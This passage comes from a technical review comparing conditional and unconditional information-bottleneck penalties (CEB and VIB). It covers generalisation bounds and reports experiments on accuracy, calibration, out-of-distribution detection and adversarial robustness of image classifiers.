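The label-frequency term arises because two random samples rarely have exactly the same number of examples in each class. Sefidgaran and colleagues call it negligible, based on a calculation for networks with 5% training error, but it matters more when the training error is zero. With ten balanced classes and 50,000 examples in each set, the label frequencies differ by about 0.015 in total, so the inequality holds automatically for any test error below 1.5%. If MDL(Q) is 0.01 bits per training example, the theorem limits the test error to roughly 4%, compared with 1% from the first two terms alone and 24% from the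 older bound.

This theory fully retains label conditioning. A representation that holds only the species has zero complexity, because all dogs have the same Z and swapping them changes nothing. Under a label-free prior that treats examples independently, the same representation would have a complexity of one bit per photograph.

Suppose the input x is one-dimensional, the correct label is 1 when x is above some threshold, and the learner estimates that threshold from n examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues object to mutual information as a measure of complexity because I(X;Ŷ) approaches H(Y) as n grows instead of shrinking, although this learner is one of the simplest there is. Their objection applies only to the unconditional term, because I(X;Ŷ|Y) goes to zero as the learned threshold approaches the correct one.

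The bound no longer contains I(X;Z|Y) under the data distribution, and the lookup table shows why that helps. Among 50,000 training photographs and 50,000 new ones there are about 50,000 cats, half with Z = 1 and half with Z = 0. A symmetric prior has to give every arrangement of those values among the cats the same probability, so the description takes about 50,000 bits, or one bit per training example. The gap of 0.5 is below h_D(0.5, 0) = 0.62, so the theorem holds. Describing the values for the training half alone would take zero bits.

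Choosing the best Q brings back a quantity close to mutual information. For a deterministic encoder, the smallest complexity that a symmetric prior can give is about 2n times the conditional information measured on the pooled examples. The breed encoder therefore has a complexity of about 6 bits per training example, and since h_D never exceeds 2, the bound is vacuous. Counting decoders gives a much better bound because the encoder has only 16 outputs, limiting the gap to about 0.10 with 1,000 photographs.

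The remedy is a lossy version of the bound, which uses a coarser encoder with almost the same generalisation gap and adds the difference between the two gaps. If the decoder labels every breed correctly, one can merge all the dogs into one representation and all the cats into another without changing any prediction. I(X;Z|Y) then drops to zero, and the first bound gives 0.13 for 1,000 photographs. The lossy version also stays finite for deterministic networks with continuous representations, which answers the first objection. How useful it is depends on whether such a coarse encoder exists for a given network.

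The 2025 paper turns the theory into a training penalty, with one mixture of Gaussians per class as the prior. The new examples aren't available in training, so the penalty uses only the training half of MDL(Q). This makes it the CEB penalty with a more flexible class-conditional prior, and Sefidgaran and colleagues find that training with it gives higher accuracy than VIB. To make the priors depend less on the training set, they update them slowly and add noise. But the training half doesn't penalise the lookup table, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't follow from a low value of this penalty.

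### The description length of the weights

Description lengths can also address I(φ;S), the term that makes Theorem 2 so hard to use. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, bound it with a short chain. Let θ be the network's weights, stored at finite precision, and let L(θ) be their length in bits under a code fixed before training. Then

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ E[L(θ)]

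The encoder's information about the training data can't exceed the encoder's entropy. Because the weights determine the encoder, that entropy is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most the average length of any code for them. A network whose weights have a short description therefore has low encoder-data information. But the description would have to be very short. A 720-bit description, which keeps the leading term of Theorem 2 below 0.1 with 50,000 examples, would store only 22 weights at 32 bits each.

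Designing a good code for millions of weights is difficult, so Yang and colleagues use one that never encodes the weights at all. In the prequential code, a sender transmits the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and the training recipe, including the random seed. They split the data into blocks. The sender encodes each block's labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver, having decoded those blocks, can train the same network. For 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, the costs might be:

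| Labels sent | Network trained on | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing (equal odds) | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 60 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 80 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 120 |

The total code length is 360 bits. Suppose the final network, trained on all 1,000 photographs, could encode the same labels in 10 bits. The prequential regret is the difference, 350 bits. If the labels were random, no network could predict the next block, so the code would take at least 1,000 bits on average. A final network that had memorised the labels would still need only about 10 bits, so the regret would be about 990 bits.

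At the end the receiver has both the labels and the final network, so the extra bits should in some sense contain a description of the weights. Yang and colleagues make this precise by proving that the expected regret is at least I(θ;Y|X), the information the weights θ contain about all the training labels Y given all the training inputs X. With a fixed random seed, this lower bound equals H(θ|X).

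The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knows the inputs, the final weights and how training works. Yang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when the network fits its training data and many different label sequences would have led to the same weights. It fails for underfitted networks, and for networks that memorise so strongly that the weights identify the labels.

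This condition is a problem when the inputs determine the labels. Someone who knows the inputs is then certain of the labels, so the condition requires the network to be certain too, with a training loss of exactly zero. In this case I(θ;Y|X), the quantity that the regret bounds, is zero anyway.

The regret therefore doesn't bound I(φ;S) in general, because the weights can depend on which inputs were in the training set, and I(θ;Y|X) excludes that dependence. For the lookup table, it excludes all of the roughly 450,000 bits, since they are all about which cats were in the sample.

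Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the test error, but it is vacuous. Their code for the weights depends on the training inputs, so the description must also specify which of the pooled examples were used for training. With n training and m test examples there are C(n+m, n) possible splits, and specifying the split divides the description's probability by that number. The theorem excludes only outcomes whose probability under a random split is below the resulting threshold. Even the outcome in which every training example is classified correctly and every test example incorrectly has probability 1/C(n+m, n), which is above the threshold, so the theorem permits a test error of 100% for any network.

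A simpler reason to expect the regret to be informative is that each network in the sequence has to predict a block of labels before training on it, so the regret is largely a sum of losses on unseen data. The lookup-table learner would have a very large regret, because it would misclassify cats as dogs in every new block. Yang and colleagues find that the regret correlates strongly with the generalisation gap, which supports the regret as a measure better than their bound does.

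### A different conditional mutual information

Papers on generalisation often use "conditional mutual information" for a quantity unrelated to I(X;Z|Y). *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) introduced this quantity. In its setup, a coin flip for each of n pairs of examples decides which member goes into the training set. The quantity is the mutual information between the trained weights and the coin flips, given all 2n examples. It is conditioned on the pool of examples, not on the label, and involves no representation.

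The n coin flips hold only n bits, so this quantity is finite even for a deterministic network with continuous weights. It is high for the lookup table. Looking up a cat shows whether it was in the training set, and three quarters of the pairs contain at least one cat, so the table reveals about 37,500 of the 50,000 flips.

A variant by Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) replaces the weights with the network's predictions. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a version that measures what the predictions reveal about the coin flips, conditioning only on the 2n labels, so label conditioning appears here too.

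*Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023), by Lyu and colleagues, builds a training penalty on Harutyunyan's variant. A second network is trained to recognise from the representations which examples were in the training set, and the penalty rises as it gets better at this. The penalty therefore targets memorisation, the lookup table's fault, which cannot be detected from I(X;Z) or I(X;Z|Y) on the training set.

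## Experiments that train with one penalty or the other

At matched weights, the exact conditional and unconditional objectives have the same best encoder. If training reached that encoder, VIB and CEB networks would classify equally well, but CEB networks often classify better. The difference could come from slack in the bounds, a prior that fits Z better under one objective, a loss that gradient descent minimises more easily, or weights that make one penalty stronger. The most informative experiments change the penalty while holding the network and data fixed, and rule out as many of these explanations as possible.

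### Sixty networks on Fashion-MNIST

Fischer compared the two penalties in 2020 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained 60 networks, four each of 15 types: a deterministic baseline, seven strengths of VIB and seven strengths of CEB. All of them use the same small residual network as encoder, a representation with only four coordinates, and a two-layer classifier. None uses dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation, which could have regularised the networks independently of the penalties.

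The strengths run from ρ = −1 to ρ = 5 in steps of 1, and a larger ρ means weaker compression. A VIB network and a CEB network with the same ρ have matching weights, so unequal weights can't explain a difference between them. VIB had the more flexible prior, with 240 Gaussians compared with ten for CEB.

CEB was more accurate than VIB at every compression strength. Fischer also reports that both kinds of network improved on the deterministic baseline, although compressing as far as ρ = −1 greatly reduced accuracy.

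To measure how much the networks were compressing, he computed a lower bound on I(X;Z) by comparing each image's distribution p(z|x) with the average of those distributions over the training batch. The highest value of this bound during training was nearly the same for VIB and CEB at each strength. At ρ = 0 (λ = 1 or β = 0.5), it was 2.3 nats for both, which is the entropy of ten equally common labels.

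At that setting the VIB networks classified noticeably worse than the CEB networks. Like the CEB networks, they seem to have held about 2.3 nats of information about the image, but with less of it about the label. By the identity, the rest must have been about variation within classes.

This is more informative than the accuracy gap alone. The exact unconditional objective at β = 0.5 is H(Y|Z) + 0.5·I(X;Z), so if two networks have the same I(X;Z), the one with higher H(Y|Z) does worse on the objective that VIB is meant to minimise. A better solution was also available. An encoder that places each class in its own Gaussian cluster has a p(z) with ten components, which a mixture of 240 can represent exactly. I take this as evidence that VIB training had trouble finding a good solution, more than that its objective favours a different one. Fischer suggests that the difficulty arises because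 the label-free prior learns about the classes only indirectly, through the encoder, whereas the class-conditional priors receive the label.

The inference has two weaknesses. The highest estimate of I(X;Z) during training may differ from the estimate at the end. The accuracies are for test images while the information estimates come from training batches, so part of the accuracy gap could be a difference in generalisation. The estimate of I(X;Z) also can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so under weak compression two networks could have the same estimate just because both have reached that limit. This shouldn't matter at 2.3 nats, which a batch of ten images could already reach.

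### Calibration, attacks and unfamiliar images

Fischer expected compression to improve more than accuracy, and he tested the same networks in several other ways. Some of these results depend on which penalty was used, and others only on its strength.

Calibration depends on the strength of the penalty. A well-calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it gives a prediction 70% confidence. All the networks he plotted drifted from underconfidence to overconfidence during training. At ρ = 0 the VIB and CEB networks ended only slightly overconfident, while at ρ = 2 both were nearly as overconfident as the deterministic baseline.

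To test adversarial robustness, he used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong answer, within a limit on the total change. None of the networks were trained on such images. He chose "trouser" as the target of every attack because it is the most distinctive class, whereas a classifier can confuse one kind of shirt with another without any attack. CEB networks resisted better than VIB networks at every strength, and better than the baseline at every strength except the weakest. Stronger compression made both CEB and VIB networks more robust. When ρ went from 0 to −1, the CEB networks gained little robustness relative to the accuracy they lost.

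CEB's advantage did not extend to every attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, succeeded on 100% of images against the deterministic network, 35.8% against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0, and 55.2% against VIB at ρ = 4.

Fischer then tested whether the networks could detect images unlike their training data. For the stochastic networks, he used each image's VIB penalty, which is large when the encoder maps the image to a region where the label-free prior assigns low probability. The CEB penalty can't be used here because it requires the label. He therefore fitted a label-free prior to each CEB network with a separate optimiser, so that the prior had no influence on the network. For the deterministic network, which has no such penalty, he used the entropy of its predictions.

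The scores below are AUROC values, where 100 means that the signal separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly and 50 is chance.

| Unfamiliar images | Deterministic | VIB, ρ = 0 | CEB, ρ = 0 | VIB, ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.5 | 57.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 88.4 | 66.7 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| Clothing turned upside down | 88.6 | 52.7 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
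| Images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack | 90.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

CEB is a far better detector than VIB at ρ = 0. But the best detector in every row is a VIB network with a much weaker penalty, ρ = 4, and no CEB network was trained at that value. Fischer concludes that keeping more than the minimum necessary information may not harm detection but losing label information does, which fits VIB's poor results at ρ = 0.

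I would not put much weight on the exact values at ρ = 0, because the AUROCs and false acceptance rates he reports for upside-down clothing can't describe the same detectors. The CEB detector accepted none of the flipped images at the threshold where it accepted 95% of normal ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 95, but the reported AUROC is 90.7. VIB's corresponding false acceptance rate of 17.3% implies an AUROC of at least 78.6, but the reported value is 52.7.

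### Random labels

The last Fashion-MNIST experiment replaced the labels with random ones that stayed fixed throughout training. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them. The deterministic networks always memorised them, starting after about 40 epochs (passes through the data). The VIB and CEB networks with ρ below 6 (λ above about 0.0025) had learned nothing after 100 epochs.

Fischer calls this dataset information-free because I(X;Y) = 0. This is true of the process that produced the labels, for which a constant Z is optimal at any positive weight. In the training set, however, each image has one fixed label, so I(X;Y) is positive. An encoder that memorises these labels gets the best possible score on the training set under either exact objective, as in the lookup-table example of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues.

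Something other than the exact objectives must therefore have prevented memorisation, most likely the difficulty of learning an arbitrary lookup table through a noisy representation. Memorising an image lowers the cross-entropy only once the encoder has separated it from its neighbours, but separating it raises the penalty immediately. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when small networks collapsed at weights where larger ones still learned. The experiment is good evidence that a noisy encoder with a penalty resists memorising, but it doesn't favour either penalty, since VIB and CEB behaved alike.

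### CIFAR-10 with the conditional penalty alone

The main accuracies in Fischer's paper are for CIFAR-10. They compare two strengths of the conditional penalty and don't include a VIB run. He trained the largest wide residual network that fit on one GPU, using 800 epochs and heavy data augmentation. The loss applied the conditional penalty in both directions, from image to label and from label to image, and the network classified with its class-conditional priors.

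He trained three networks at ρ = 0 and three at ρ = 5 and selected the most accurate of each three on the test set. The selected networks reached 97.51% at ρ = 0 and 97.06% at ρ = 5, a difference of 45 images out of 10,000. This difference is harder to interpret because he used the same test images to choose the networks. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to resemble the original, the gap was wider, with 93.6% at ρ = 0 and 91.9% at ρ = 5.

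The exact objective has the same optimum at every ρ here, so this gap too must come from the approximations or from training. Still, the result suggests that a fairly strong conditional penalty need not reduce accuracy on natural photographs. Accuracy was 0.19 percentage points higher than that of a published wide residual network with the same augmentation, but that network also differed in depth and width.

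Fischer also compared the ρ = 0 network with one that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. The CEB network was more accurate under every size of attack he tried, except for mid-sized attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Images built to fool the ρ = 5 network or the adversarially trained one were even less effective against the CEB network. He reads this as evidence that the defence doesn't merely hide the gradients that attackers follow. The attacks used only seven gradient steps, so a longer search could have found more failures.

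### Learned class priors against a fixed prior

Later experiments repeated the comparison with other networks and priors, and in most of them VIB had the weaker prior. Sefidgaran and colleagues, in the earlier of their two papers, trained a small convolutional encoder with a linear decoder on CIFAR-10. Their class-conditional version has five Gaussian priors for each of the ten classes, and a running average updates their means and variances during training. Its test accuracy, averaged over five runs, was about 2.5 points higher than VIB's.

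The VIB networks used a single, fixed standard Gaussian as their prior. The new method used fifty learnable, class-specific priors, so it changed three things at once. A VIB network with a learned, label-free mixture of fifty Gaussians would have shown how much of the 2.5 points came from the label. Sefidgaran and colleagues did not include one, and they present the result as an advantage of priors that depend on the data.

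Their penalty is also not quite a bound on I(X;Z|Y). For each image, the program finds the closest of the five priors for its class and penalises only the divergence from that one. If the encoder sorts the dogs into five equally common groups and each group matches its own prior exactly, the penalty is zero, although Z contains log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information beyond the label. The looser penalty could itself help accuracy by letting the network keep some structure within each class.

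In the 2025 paper, Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced the choice of the closest prior with a proper mixture of Gaussians for each class. The mixture also adds a penalty for the group that an image belongs to. They tested it on four image classification datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), USPS and INTEL. The encoders were a small convolutional network (CNN4) and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

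| Encoder and dataset | No penalty | VIB | Several priors per class | Gaussian mixture per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN4, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| CNN4, USPS | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| CNN4, INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even without standard deviations. Going from VIB to several priors per class gains 0.3 to 2.3 points, and going from there to a mixture per class gains another 0.8 to 3.4. The second gain is larger in every row. The last two columns both condition on the label, so on these datasets the form of the class-conditional penalty mattered more than the switch from a label-free prior to class-conditional ones.

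The mixture method differs from the older one in more than the shape of the prior. It penalises a blurred version of the representation, adds noise to the priors as it updates them, and estimates the divergence from the mixture by averaging an upper and a lower approximation, so its penalty isn't strictly an upper bound either. It also has more settings to adjust, including the number of components and three update rates. Sefidgaran and colleagues report each method's highest average test accuracy over the penalty weights they tried. This treats the methods evenly with respect to the weight, but selecting on test data favours methods whose accuracy varies more with their settings.

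The accuracies are also low for these datasets. A ResNet18 gets 82.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% for the much larger networks in the 2020 experiments. An extra regulariser has more room to help when the baseline is weak.

### One penalty, the other, or both

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two penalties. They trained the same network with no penalty, with the conditional penalty, with the unconditional penalty and with both, using ten random seeds per setting for the main comparisons. The unconditional penalty uses a fixed label-free prior, and the conditional one uses the simplex-shaped class priors described earlier.

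Their largest gains are with few training images on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells in eight classes. With all 11,959 training images, balanced accuracy was 92.90% without a penalty, 94.36% with the conditional penalty and 94.52% with both penalties. With 1% of the data (20 images per class), it was 63.49% without a penalty and 72.22% with both.

The conditional penalty alone reached 71.84%, with a standard deviation of 1.78 points, so it accounts for 8.4 of the 8.7 points that the combination gained. The remaining 0.4 is within the noise. Zhang and colleagues trained the combination at this setting in three sets of runs, which averaged 72.22%, 72.11% and 71.29%. These averages differ from each other by up to 0.93 points, which is more than any of them differs from the conditional penalty's result.

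Adding the unconditional penalty therefore did little here, but that doesn't show that conditioning on the label caused the improvement. Testing that requires comparing the two single penalties with each other. The table gives this comparison for the remaining experiments, with standard deviations over runs. Classification scores are balanced accuracies, and segmentation scores are intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area that either covers. All scores are in per cent.

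| Task | No penalty | Conditional | Unconditional | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST, 4 images per class | 45.3 ± 1.8 | 46.5 ± 3.1 | 47.1 ± 3.0 | 48.7 ± 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 56.0 ± 0.5 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 58.0 ± 0.2 |
| Retinal vessels, DRIVE | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 58.2 ± 0.4 | 58.2 ± 0.4 | 58.3 ± 0.5 |
| Retinal vessels, STARE | 50.5 ± 3.1 | 53.1 ± 1.6 | 53.0 ± 1.2 | 53.2 ± 1.5 |
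| Retinal vessels, CHASEDB1 | 55.3 ± 0.7 | 57.2 ± 0.3 | 57.2 ± 0.4 | 57.4 ± 0.4 |
| Glands, 120 images | 81.3 ± 0.1 | 81.2 ± 0.5 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 81.6 ± 0.2 |
| Glands, 8 images | 60.1 ± 1.5 | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
| Glands, 4 images | 53.7 ± 2.5 | 54.4 ± 2.0 | 54.6 ± 2.2 | 54.8 ± 2.2 |

Either penalty usually scores higher than no penalty, and in most rows the two score almost the same. On BloodMNIST with four images per class, the unconditional penalty scores 0.6 points higher than the conditional one, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100 and the retinal images, the two penalties are within 0.2 points of each other. With four images per class on CIFAR-100, the conditional penalty scored 30.04%, the unconditional penalty 30.12% and the combination 30.18%.

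The exception is the glands with eight training images, where the conditional penalty alone scored nearly 6 points lower than no penalty, and its results varied about three times as much between runs. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that the learned class means drift without a fixed prior, because the conditional penalty doesn't penalise moving whole classes. The combination does have a fixed prior, and it doesn't show this failure.

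The segmentation experiments also condition on the number of foreground pixels in the three-by-three block around each pixel, rather than on the pixel's own label. This count gives some information about the shape of the nearby region. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two other conditions, the pixel's label and the exact pattern of the block. The average score over four datasets was 62.40% with the label, 62.66% with the count and 62.75% with the pattern, so the choice made little difference.

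### How strength and geometry affect the four-way comparison

Combining the penalties gives the highest mean in every row, but it also usually applies more compression. With exact terms, the two penalties together act like a single conditional penalty, whose weight is approximately the sum of the two when both are small. On BloodMNIST with four images per class, the conditional run used a weight of 0.00067, the unconditional run used 0.0013, and the combined run used both, for an effective weight of 0.0020. The scores rise with the effective weight, from 45.3 with no penalty to 46.5 for the conditional run, 47.1 for the unconditional run and 48.7 for the combined run. Stronger compression could explain the whole pattern, without any benefit from having two kinds of penalty.

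The runs with 1% of the data come close to testing this explanation, because the penalty strengths were nearly equal. The combined weights add up to 0.0030, and the conditional run used 0.0027. The two scores were also nearly equal.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights on validation data. In several experiments, however, each single-penalty run keeps its weight from the combined run and sets the other weight to zero. That is a sensible way to see what each term contributes, but a fair comparison would have tuned each single penalty separately. On the full BloodMNIST set, they tried a grid of weights for both terms. Moderate weights did better than none, and very large ones were not reliably better. A similar grid would have been more useful for the small training sets, where the gains are largest.

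They also compared the combination with regularisers that involve no information theory. With 1% of BloodMNIST and five seeds per method, strong weight decay gave 62.21%, dropout 63.32%, label smoothing 65.05% and centre loss 68.85%, against 71.29% for the combination. Centre loss penalises the distance between each image's representation and the centre of its class. The CEB penalty with unit variances contains nearly the same term, half the squared distance from the class mean, but centre loss adds no noise to the representation.

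It closed more than half of the gap between 63.49% and 71.29%. On CIFAR-100 with 20 images per class it scored 57.98%, about the same as all three information penalties. Much of the benefit of the conditional penalty on small datasets may come simply from drawing each class together. Measurements of the representations fit this explanation. In one BloodMNIST run with 1% of the data, the ratio of the spread within classes to the squared distance between them fell from 1.97 without a penalty to 0.35 with both penalties. Zhang and colleagues note that such statistics are not estimates of I(X;Z) or I(X;Z|Y).

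### Whether VIB had an equal chance

The studies differ most in how they treat the label-free side of the comparison.

| Study | Prior for VIB | Prior for the conditional penalty | Penalty weights | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, Fashion-MNIST | Learned mixture of 240 Gaussians | One learned Gaussian per class | Seven matched strengths | 4 |
| Sefidgaran and colleagues, first paper | Fixed standard Gaussian | Five learned Gaussians per class | Same form of objective for both | 5 |
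| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed label-free prior | One Gaussian per class, with learned means | One setting per method and task | 10 |

Fischer's Fashion-MNIST experiment controls for confounds best. VIB had the richer prior, the penalty weights were matched at seven strengths, and he measured how much information the networks kept. CEB still did better throughout. The result is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that VIB loses because its prior can't represent separate classes. But the experiment used one small dataset, a four-dimensional representation and four runs per type, and a prior that can represent separate classes may still be hard to fit. A mixture prior also makes the gradients of the VIB penalty noisier.

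Zhang and colleagues use more runs, more datasets and a prior that puts VIB at a disadvantage, yet they find the two penalties almost level. This counts against the view that conditioning on the label is important in itself. With weights of 0.003 or less, though, the penalties are a small part of the loss. In the dog-and-cat example, a single Gaussian prior favoured poorly separated classes only when β was above about 0.34. The Fashion-MNIST experiments extend to that range, but the BloodMNIST experiments do not. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because their penalties differ in strength, with the label-free prior doing real damage only when compression is heavy.

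No experiment in this group compares CEB, trained with its class-conditional priors, with VIB, trained with the average of those same priors, at matched weights and with the same classifier. This comparison would help to separate the explanations because both networks would have equally rich priors. If both also classified with the priors, their losses would be identical up to scale and a constant. Any remaining accuracy gap would then have to come from the optimiser, which could be tested by rescaling one of the losses.

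## Robustness, shifted data and what the conditional penalty discards

Most of the test images in these experiments resembled the training images. Compression could matter more when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label. If Z contains only the information that a photograph shows a dog, fog or camera noise can change the prediction only by making the encoder mistake the dog for something else. But a representation that omits the background can't help anyone notice that the background is unusual.

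### Corrupted and attacked photographs

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the conditional penalty, at strengths from ρ = −1 to ρ = 5, and one deterministic network without the penalty. Every network with ρ below 1 (λ above 0.37) collapsed to chance accuracy, although the penalty started near zero and rose gradually. Fischer and Alemi attribute this to limited capacity, as Wu and colleagues had for their smaller networks. The other 17 classified 93.9% to 95.1% of clean images correctly, against 94.4% for the deterministic network, so compression at these strengths barely reduced accuracy.

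They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. When the attack limited the total change to an image, the deterministic network classified 66% of images correctly and the CEB networks over 80%. When it limited the change to each pixel, the deterministic network fell to 8%, while many CEB networks beat the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which had trained on that attack. Robustness rose as ρ fell, but it also depended on a design choice unrelated to the penalty, which was to leave out batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. CEB networks with batch normalisation rarely got above 10% under the per-pixel attack.

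Random corruptions such as blur and noise are a milder test. On CIFAR-10, the corruption score, which is a network's error as a percentage of a baseline network's error, was 61.2 at ρ = 5 and 52.0 at ρ = 0. (The ρ = 0 network must come from a separate run, since none of the 25 learned at that strength.) The data augmentation included brightness and contrast changes, which are also among the test corruptions, so the scores are useful only for comparing these two networks.

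Fischer and Alemi trained six networks on ImageNet with plain cross-entropy and 80 with CEB, at ρ from 1 to 10. CEB raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points for the two networks without data augmentation and by 1.6 and 1.8 points for the two widest. It also lowered errors on corrupted images, for example from 71.3% to 65.4% under Gaussian noise for a ResNet50 without augmentation.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on two harder tests, for the CEB network with the best clean accuracy in each group. The first test, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers. The second is a 20-step PGD attack towards a randomly chosen wrong class, with a limit on the change to each pixel.

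| Network | ImageNet-A, plain | ImageNet-A, CEB | Attack, plain | Attack, CEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no augmentation | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ResNet50, double width | 9.5 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ResNet152, no augmentation | 6.6 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| ResNet152 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| ResNet152, double width | 13.8 | 16.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The gains on ImageNet-A are consistent but small, between 0.3 and 2.5 points. The gains under attack are large, but only for the deeper network. The study included no VIB networks, so it is evidence that the conditional penalty is better than no penalty, but it doesn't show whether conditioning on the label contributed to the gains.

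### What stronger attacks left of the gains

If the loss is nearly flat around an image, its slope gives PGD no direction to follow, and the attack can fail even when a nearby image would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested VIB and CEB networks for it in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi, a co-author, had worked on both methods.

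The MNIST attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same grey, so a competent attack should reduce any classifier to 10% accuracy. VIB networks scored above 10% under a single-step attack, so the attack was failing. When Korshunova and colleagues ran PGD from random starting points with a limit of 0.2, accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. With a limit of 0.1, the VIB networks could be less robust than a deterministic one.

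A ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds per setting. Under 20-step PGD, some networks trained without any penalty beat the 45.8% accuracy of Madry's adversarially trained network. Since nothing had made those networks robust, 20-step PGD was clearly not a reliable test. A mixture of attacks with up to 200 steps, several restarts and different loss functions then reduced every deterministic network to 0%. The CEB networks varied a great deal between seeds, and the best, at ρ = 2, kept 15.8%.

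Korshunova and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether the bottleneck helps at all. The 15.8% is the best of many runs, and a stronger attack might lower it. Accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, and this includes the 15% to 20% that CEB networks kept on ImageNet. The claim that CEB outperforms adversarial training is no longer supported. The results on corruptions and ImageNet-A still hold, because those tests don't use gradients.

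A toy problem suggests why VIB may fall short of the theory. The label determines the sign of a first number, whose magnitude is at most 10. A second number has magnitude at most 1 and the same sign as the first 90% of the time. The best encoder under the exact objective transmits only the sign of the first number, which is 1 bit. The trained VIB network also relied on the second number, so shifting that number by 1 was enough to make the network misclassify inputs.

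### Noise and attacks on spiking networks

Zha and colleagues compare the conditional penalty with unconditional ones in spiking networks. Their baselines are VIB with a standard normal prior and two variants that raise the unconditional penalty to the second or fourth power. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the stronger of two noise levels.

| Noise and dataset | No penalty | VIB | Squared | Fourth power | Conditional |
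|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of pixels black or white, CIFAR-10 | 85.59 | 86.61 | 86.88 | 86.31 | 87.13 |
| 30% of pixels black or white, CIFAR-100 | 55.90 | 57.08 | 57.49 | 56.61 | 58.40 |
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10 | 78.48 | 81.44 | 81.21 | 81.36 | 81.78 |
| Gaussian, CIFAR-100 | 50.21 | 50.72 | 50.65 | 51.19 | 51.32 |
| Rayleigh (skewed), CIFAR-10 | 64.89 | 65.33 | 66.17 | 64.62 | 66.52 |
| Rayleigh (skewed), CIFAR-100 | 45.91 | 45.39 | 45.99 | 46.06 | 46.60 |

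Including Fashion-MNIST and the weaker noise level, the conditional penalty came first in 15 of 18 settings. It never led the runner-up by as much as a point, and its average lead over VIB was about 0.7 points. This consistency is some evidence for the conditional penalty, but the conditional networks also had learned priors while VIB had a fixed one, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the priors.

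The accuracies are surprisingly high. The networks got over 80% on CIFAR-10 even though the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation equal to the whole range of pixel values. This would be easier to explain if the networks had also been trained on noisy images, in which case the table would measure how well they learn from noisy data more than how well they handle noise absent from training.

Zha and colleagues found that more compression did not improve robustness when they varied λ from 0.2 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10. When they added noise inside the simulated neurons, accuracy fell steadily as λ rose, at every noise level. Changing λ made little difference when they added Gaussian noise to the images.

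Under attack the gains look much larger. PGD attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel reduced an ordinary spiking network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.02%, while a network trained with the conditional penalty kept 26.65%. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 92.94% to 89.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.80% to 64.73% on CIFAR-100. The attacks used only seven steps, and even 20-step attacks have misled researchers on ordinary networks. Spiking networks also have no true gradient, so the attacker has to follow an approximate one. The penalty was compared with an ordinary network and one other defence but not with VIB, so the results can't show that conditioning on the label helped.

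### What a code for the label leaves out

With deterministic labels, I(X;Z|Y) = 0 makes Z a code for the label, perhaps with noise added. One inequality gives the cost exactly. Let W be anything else one might want to know about the input, such as breed, pose or hospital of origin. Z and the label together hold at least as much information about W as Z alone, and the encoder has access to W only through X, so

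I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The first term is the information the label reveals about W. Z can hold at most I(X;Z|Y) of further information about W, and the penalty drives that quantity to zero. In the toy photographs, the breed has 4 bits of entropy and the species reveals 1 of them, so a fully compressed Z loses the other 3, along with all information about the lighting.

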